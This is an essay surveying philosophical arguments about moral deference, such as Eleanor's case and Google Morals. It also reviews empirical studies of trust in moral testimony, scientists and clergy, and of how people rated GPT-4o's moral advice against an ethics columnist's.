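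Kenneth Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that people can sometimes get moral understanding from what others tell them. In one example, Sascha thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent animals because their lives are worth more than the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish in a restaurant, his sister Audrey tells him he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart. Sascha already has a reason not to eat intelligent animals, so he understands at once why he shouldn't eat cuttlefish.

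Boyd calls such testimony cooperative, because what the listener learns depends partly on their own earlier thinking. Similarly, when one physicist tells another what a difficult paper is about, the listener learns more than a layperson would from the same words.

The cuttlefish example is convincing, but it shows little about Eleanor's case. Sascha relies on his sister for a fact about animals and could draw the moral conclusion himself, so his deference is impure. In another of Boyd's examples, which is closer to a moral lesson, a girl who knows why she mustn't hit her sister learns from her mother that it is just as wrong to hit her brother. Fileva would say that once the girl sees why, her belief no longer rests on her mother's word. Boyd thinks it still does, because she would give it up if she stopped trusting her mother. That might be true of a small child, but an older one would probably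 have seen for herself by then that hitting her brother hurts him.

Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, defend people who know a reason but can't see why it is decisive. A union member may know from a more experienced colleague that solidarity is the reason to go on strike now, but not see why it outweighs the reasons against. Jones and Schroeter think she can still strike out of solidarity, and not merely because her colleague said so. Hills accepts that people can learn reasons this way but denies that they can then act for those reasons.

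The disagreement matters because people often have to make moral decisions together. Jones and Schroeter describe a university committee that is appointing a philosopher and has agreed to look for philosophical excellence. The philosophers on the committee think one candidate is clearly the best, but they can't convince the Dean, who judges research by the standards of his own field and threatens to block the appointment. If he trusted them, he could support the candidate because the work is excellent, even though he can't see its excellence for himself.

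Moral decisions can go wrong in the same way. A person who judges well about justice in public life may judge badly about justice in the family, but assume she is equally good at both. Jones and Schroeter sum up her attitude as "convince me, or you must be wrong". They think people in positions of power are especially prone to it. In Jones's earlier example of Peter and his housemates, Peter ought to resist this attitude.

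This usefully corrects Fileva's picture, because a group that decides together needs members who will sometimes give way as well as members who think for themselves. But the Dean has a reason not to give way every time, since philosophers may favour candidates who think as they do, and a Dean who always gave way couldn't prevent that.

### Believing that the universe is expanding

Suppose a woman who has never studied science takes physicists' word that the universe is expanding. She has most of the shortcomings that Hills finds in Eleanor. She doesn't know that light from distant galaxies is shifted towards the red end of the spectrum, or why astronomers take this as evidence of expansion. If someone asks her whether the earth is expanding too, she has no idea.

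So deference leaves people without understanding in physics as well as in ethics. Sliwa notes that we value scientific understanding too, and that textbooks and lectures, which are forms of testimony, help people acquire it. If ethics is different, it may be because understanding matters more there.

There are some good reasons to think it does. The woman who believes the universe is expanding will probably never have to act on that belief, whereas Eleanor will have to decide about eggs and leather shoes. People can also fairly ask Eleanor for her reasons. If she tells her brother that he shouldn't serve beef, he will want to know what is wrong with it, and Knutzen thinks it disappointing if all she can do is cite her friend. Nobody is entitled to a justification from the other woman, because her belief doesn't imply that they should do anything.

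If this is the difference, deferring about facts should look worse when the person needs to understand them, and sometimes it does. Howell thinks there would be something wrong with a leading physicist who accepted a colleague's solution to the problem of quantum gravity without checking the work. A parent who gives a diabetic child the prescribed insulin without knowing what it does may make a dangerous mistake on a day when the child skips lunch.

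Moral deference should also look better when the person has less need to understand the issue. If you will never have to allocate scarce kidneys, taking an ethicist's word about how hospitals should do it does seem less odd than taking a friend's word about the ethics of what you eat every day.

Howell considers the idea that moral judgement is everybody's job, just as physics is the physicist's, but isn't satisfied with it. He imagines Gary, who doesn't trust his own moral judgement and always follows Google Morals. Gary says that if moral deliberation is his job, he quits, and that the least he can do is make sure he acts correctly. Howell also points out that nobody thinks we should all be our own doctors just because we all have bodies.

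The need for understanding doesn't explain everything, either. The parent of the diabetic child is badly prepared, but we don't think worse of their character for asking a doctor. We might think worse of a person who has to ask whether it is wrong to let the child go hungry. Howell and Fletcher explain that reaction better, because they expect moral beliefs to come with feelings and desires.

### What moderate pessimists and optimists still dispute

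Many pessimists now defend a moderate view. Fileva thinks only that there is a presumption against deferring on moral questions, which good reasons can overturn, and none against deferring on ordinary facts. Adina Covaci argues in her doctoral thesis, *Against Moral Deference* (2019), that deferring can be bad in one respect even when it is the best thing to do overall. Optimists' examples of sensible deference therefore don't refute this kind of pessimism.

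Optimists can reply that deferring is more like using a crutch. Someone who needs a crutch is worse off than someone who can walk unaided, but the crutch isn't the problem. Sliwa says much the same about the man who phones before saving the child. He doesn't deserve full credit because of his ignorance, and he would be no better if he hadn't phoned. Eleanor lacks something compared with someone who understands why eating meat is wrong, but she seems better off than she would have been without her friend's advice.

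Covaci objects mainly to repeated deference, because a person who keeps deferring doesn't exercise or develop her own ability to decide what to do. Knutzen thinks how people first come to hold a moral belief matters less than what sustains it later. Nobody minds if someone who learned about arctic foxes from a friend can still cite only that friend twenty years later. But it is disappointing if Eleanor, who took her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, still has no other reason to give after twenty years.

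An optimist can agree that this is disappointing but blame Eleanor's failure to think about it afterwards, not her decision to ask. Much then depends on whether asking makes people less likely to think. Covaci's worry is plausible, but so is Sliwa's suggestion that people who take advice on difficult cases get better at judging for themselves, as trainee doctors do when they ask a supervisor about an X-ray. To find out which happens more often, philosophers would need to follow people who often take moral advice and see how they judge when there is nobody to ask, since thinking about Eleanor can't settle it.

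## Whom people trust on moral questions and on science

Most arguments about Eleanor begin from the claim that her deference seems odd, and for years the only evidence for it was philosophers' own reactions to such cases. Howell, for instance, wrote that Google Morals seemed a bad way to go "to many, myself included". If other people don't share this reaction, there may be little for philosophers to explain.

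### Andow's experiment

In *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, Andow (2019) reported the first experiment on whether people trust what others tell them about morality. In October 2016 he recruited 301 people online, about 30 per cent of whom had studied some philosophy at university. He randomly assigned them to answer questions about size, morality or beauty.

People in the morality group imagined that a friend had told them a particular action was immoral. Andow asked whether it was legitimate to rely solely on the friend in forming their opinion, and whether they would know that the action was immoral if they did. They then answered the same questions about relying on "firsthand experience". The other groups considered whether a painting was large or whether it was beautiful. Answers ran from −100 (completely illegitimate, or definitely don't know) to 100 (completely legitimate, or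 definitely do know). The table gives the averages.

| Question | Painting is large | Action is immoral | Painting is beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legitimate to rely on a friend? | −1 | −32 | −48 |
| Is it legitimate to rely on firsthand experience? | 47 | 31 | 56 |
| Do you know it from a friend? | 47 | −22 | −38 |
| Do you know it from firsthand experience? | 46 | 37 | 53 |

People thought a friend's word gave them knowledge of a painting's size as well as seeing it did, but a friend's word that an action was immoral scored 69 points lower on knowledge.

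The results on legitimacy are less clear. Participants rated relying on a friend as 30 points less legitimate for morality than for size, but they also rated relying on firsthand experience lower for morality. The gap between the friend and firsthand experience was somewhat wider for morality, but this could have been due to chance. These answers may therefore partly reflect wariness about moral opinions from any source. It is also unclear what firsthand experience of an action's immorality would be, and different participants may have imagined different things.

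### Disagreement, deception and objectivity

Andow also tested three possible explanations. He asked participants how often people disagree about the kind of question they had been given, and how often people lie about their opinions on it or pretend to be good judges. To find out whether participants thought there was a fact of the matter, he described an argument between John and Fred. In the morality group, John says it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it isn't. In the size group, they argue about whether the Empire State Building is large.

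He then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a difference a third factor explains. For example, people might expect more disagreement about morals than about size, and those who expect more disagreement might also think it less legitimate to rely on a friend. If the gap between the two groups shrinks once the analysis accounts for expected disagreement, the reduction is the part of the gap that expected disagreement explains.

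Beliefs about disagreement explained 36 per cent of the gap in legitimacy between morality and size, and beliefs about deception explained 35 per cent. The two figures can't be added, because people who expect a lot of disagreement may also expect a lot of deception. Neither set of beliefs explained a significant part of the much larger gap in knowledge.

Beliefs about objectivity didn't explain either gap. Participants were more inclined to say that there was no fact of the matter about whether the Empire State Building is large than about whether hitting people for no reason is wrong. Andow warns that this may be due to his examples, since hitting people for no reason is an unusually clear moral question and "large" is an unusually vague word. A question about abortion might have produced a different result. But doubts about objectivity did explain part of the gap between beauty and size,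 including 17 per cent of the gap in knowledge, so his method could detect such an effect. The results give some support to McGrath's view that emotivist thinking is not the reason ordinary people find moral deference odd.

All this evidence is correlational. People who already dislike taking moral advice might therefore say that moral advisers are often frauds, which would produce much the same results.

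### What the experiment does to the debate

Philosophers can now be more confident that they didn't invent the asymmetry, because it appeared among people who mostly had no training in philosophy, and in questions that didn't mention eating meat, trolley problems or any other standard example.

Andow thinks his results also challenge Hills and Blanchard, who both accept that people can learn moral truths by deferring to others. His participants doubted that a friend's word gave them moral knowledge at all. Hills could answer that people sometimes say "know" when they mean "understand", and Andow accepts that this is possible.

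A simpler reply is that Eleanor knows her friend is reliable, whereas Andow told his participants nothing about theirs. They may have assumed that an ordinary friend is a fair judge of whether a painting is large but no better than they are at judging right and wrong. That would fit Davia and Palmira's explanation, and McGrath's point that people usually lack good evidence about whom to believe. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a friend who has an excellent record on moral questions, and it isn't obvious how to describe such a record convincingly.

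The experiment also didn't test the comparison with physics, because anyone who visits the gallery can see how big the painting is, while almost nobody can check that the universe is expanding. Nor does the experiment show whether the asymmetry is parochial, as Williamson suspects, or weaker in societies that encourage deference, as Fileva's theory predicts. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people in such societies the same questions.

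### Trust in scientists

In a much larger survey, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) questioned 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and no country had low trust overall.

People were more confident in scientists' ability than in their character. 78 per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but 57 per cent thought most scientists were honest and 56 per cent thought most were concerned about people's well-being. Most of the others chose the middle of the scale rather than a negative answer.

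Cologna and colleagues found that university education made little difference to trust in scientists overall, and in most countries they found little or no evidence of an effect. Many people evidently trust scientists without having learned much science, as Hardwig trusted physicists about relativity. Religious people trusted scientists slightly more than other people did, though this varied a good deal between countries. Scientists and religious teachers therefore don't seem to be competing for the same trust.

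In October 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in the United States how much confidence they had in various groups to act in the public's best interests. Of those asked, 77 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists, down from 87 per cent in April 2020, and 56 per cent said the same of religious leaders. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists*, 90 per cent of Democrats have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 65 per cent of Republicans.

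Trust in science may have fallen outside the United States since the 68-country survey. Salisbury's *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* (October 2026) describes a survey of more than 140,000 people in which trust declined worldwide, with the United States a surprising exception.

### Clergy, professors and nurses

Gallup asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethical standards of people in different occupations. In December 2025, 27 per cent rated clergy high or very high, down from 56 per cent in the early 2000s, according to Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans' Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low*. Gallup notes that clergy and pharmacists usually came top before nurses were added to the list in 1999. Nurses now lead with 75 per cent.

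The figure for college teachers was 42 per cent in 2023, down from 54 per cent in 2009 (Gallup, 2024). Gallup didn't ask about them in 2024.

In October, 56 per cent of Americans told Pew they had confidence in religious leaders, but in December only 27 per cent told Gallup they thought highly of clergy's ethics. The polls asked different questions, and Gallup lets people answer "average" while Pew offers no middle option. Someone who thinks the clergy are about as honest as everybody else could easily count as trusting them in Pew's poll but not in Gallup's.

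Both poll questions measure trust in people's honesty, not readiness to adopt their moral views, so neither is about moral expertise. A man may rate nurses' honesty highly because he trusts them not to steal his medicine, and still have no interest in what they think about euthanasia. A Catholic may have a low opinion of priests' honesty, perhaps because of the abuse that Coady discussed, and still accept the Church's teaching on euthanasia.

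### Physicists by name

Pollsters seldom ask about trust in physicists, and even more rarely about trust in moral philosophers. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* (Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens, 2024), a study of 2,780 people in the United States, is an exception for physicists. They scored 5.33 out of 7 for trust, slightly below marine biologists, who scored highest at 5.54. Economists scored 4.28 and political scientists 3.71. Philosophers were not on the list, which came from an earlier study in which Americans named as many scientific occupations as they could.

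Participants rated physicists higher for competence (6.34) than for morality (5.45). Yet across all 45 occupations, trust in scientists correlated more strongly with their perceived morality than with their perceived competence. Perceived morality mattered most for scientists who work on contentious subjects, such as climatologists. Perhaps people who can't assess the evidence in a public dispute judge the scientist's character instead, as they often have to with a moral adviser.

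Gligorić and colleagues also tried to measure how far people would follow scientists. Participants imagined having to solve a complex national problem and divided 100 points of influence among seven sources of advice, including themselves. When the scientists were physicists, they got about 29 points. On average, participants gave scientists of all kinds about 26 points, other citizens 18 and themselves 17. So participants were far from deferring completely even to trusted experts, although they had been told that scientists' advice would be useful. This is reasonable if the problem involved values as well as facts.

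### A language model and an ethics columnist

Experiments in which people rate moral advice come closer to measuring perceived moral expertise. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas. Some of the advice came from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, and some from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

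Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used the same column and the older GPT-4 in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Before seeing any advice, people preferred to consult the AI on 27 per cent of dilemmas. Other participants, who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled, found the AI's more useful 47 per cent of the time. Without labels, the figure was 54 per cent. The rise from 27 to 47 is hard to interpret because the first question was whom people would like to ask and the second was which advice was more useful. The difference between 47 and 54 must come from the labels, since the advice was the same.

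In a pilot study, Meincke and colleagues also consulted a small panel of academics and clergy. Those who compared unlabelled advice chose the AI's slightly more often than Appiah's, but they were too few to show a real preference.

These ratings show which advice people found convincing. Like Ruth, they had no independent way to check whether it was right, so they may have favoured an adviser who shared their prejudices. The researcher Maier similarly told PsyPost that advice can seem compelling without being sound. This applies to Appiah's advice too.

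### Popularity and reliability

Surveys can test philosophers' claims about how people react to moral deference, but they can't show who deserves to be trusted. Cologna and colleagues say that low trust in scientists is sometimes warranted, citing unethical experiments on non-white people. Someone who refused to take part in medical research because of that history might have been a better judge of scientists than someone who trusted them completely.

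Researchers could test whether public trust in weather forecasters reflects their skill by comparing it with the forecasters' track records, but they have no such records for clergy or ethicists. The fall in Gallup's figure for clergy might mean that clergy have become less honest, that people have learned about old wrongs, or that fewer Americans are religious. Knowing which of these is true would not show whether clergy are right about moral questions such as divorce.

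Surveys may be more useful for finding out why people reject advice. Andow's results suggest that people distrust moral advisers partly because they expect deception. If so, ethicists might reduce that distrust by disclosing who pays them.
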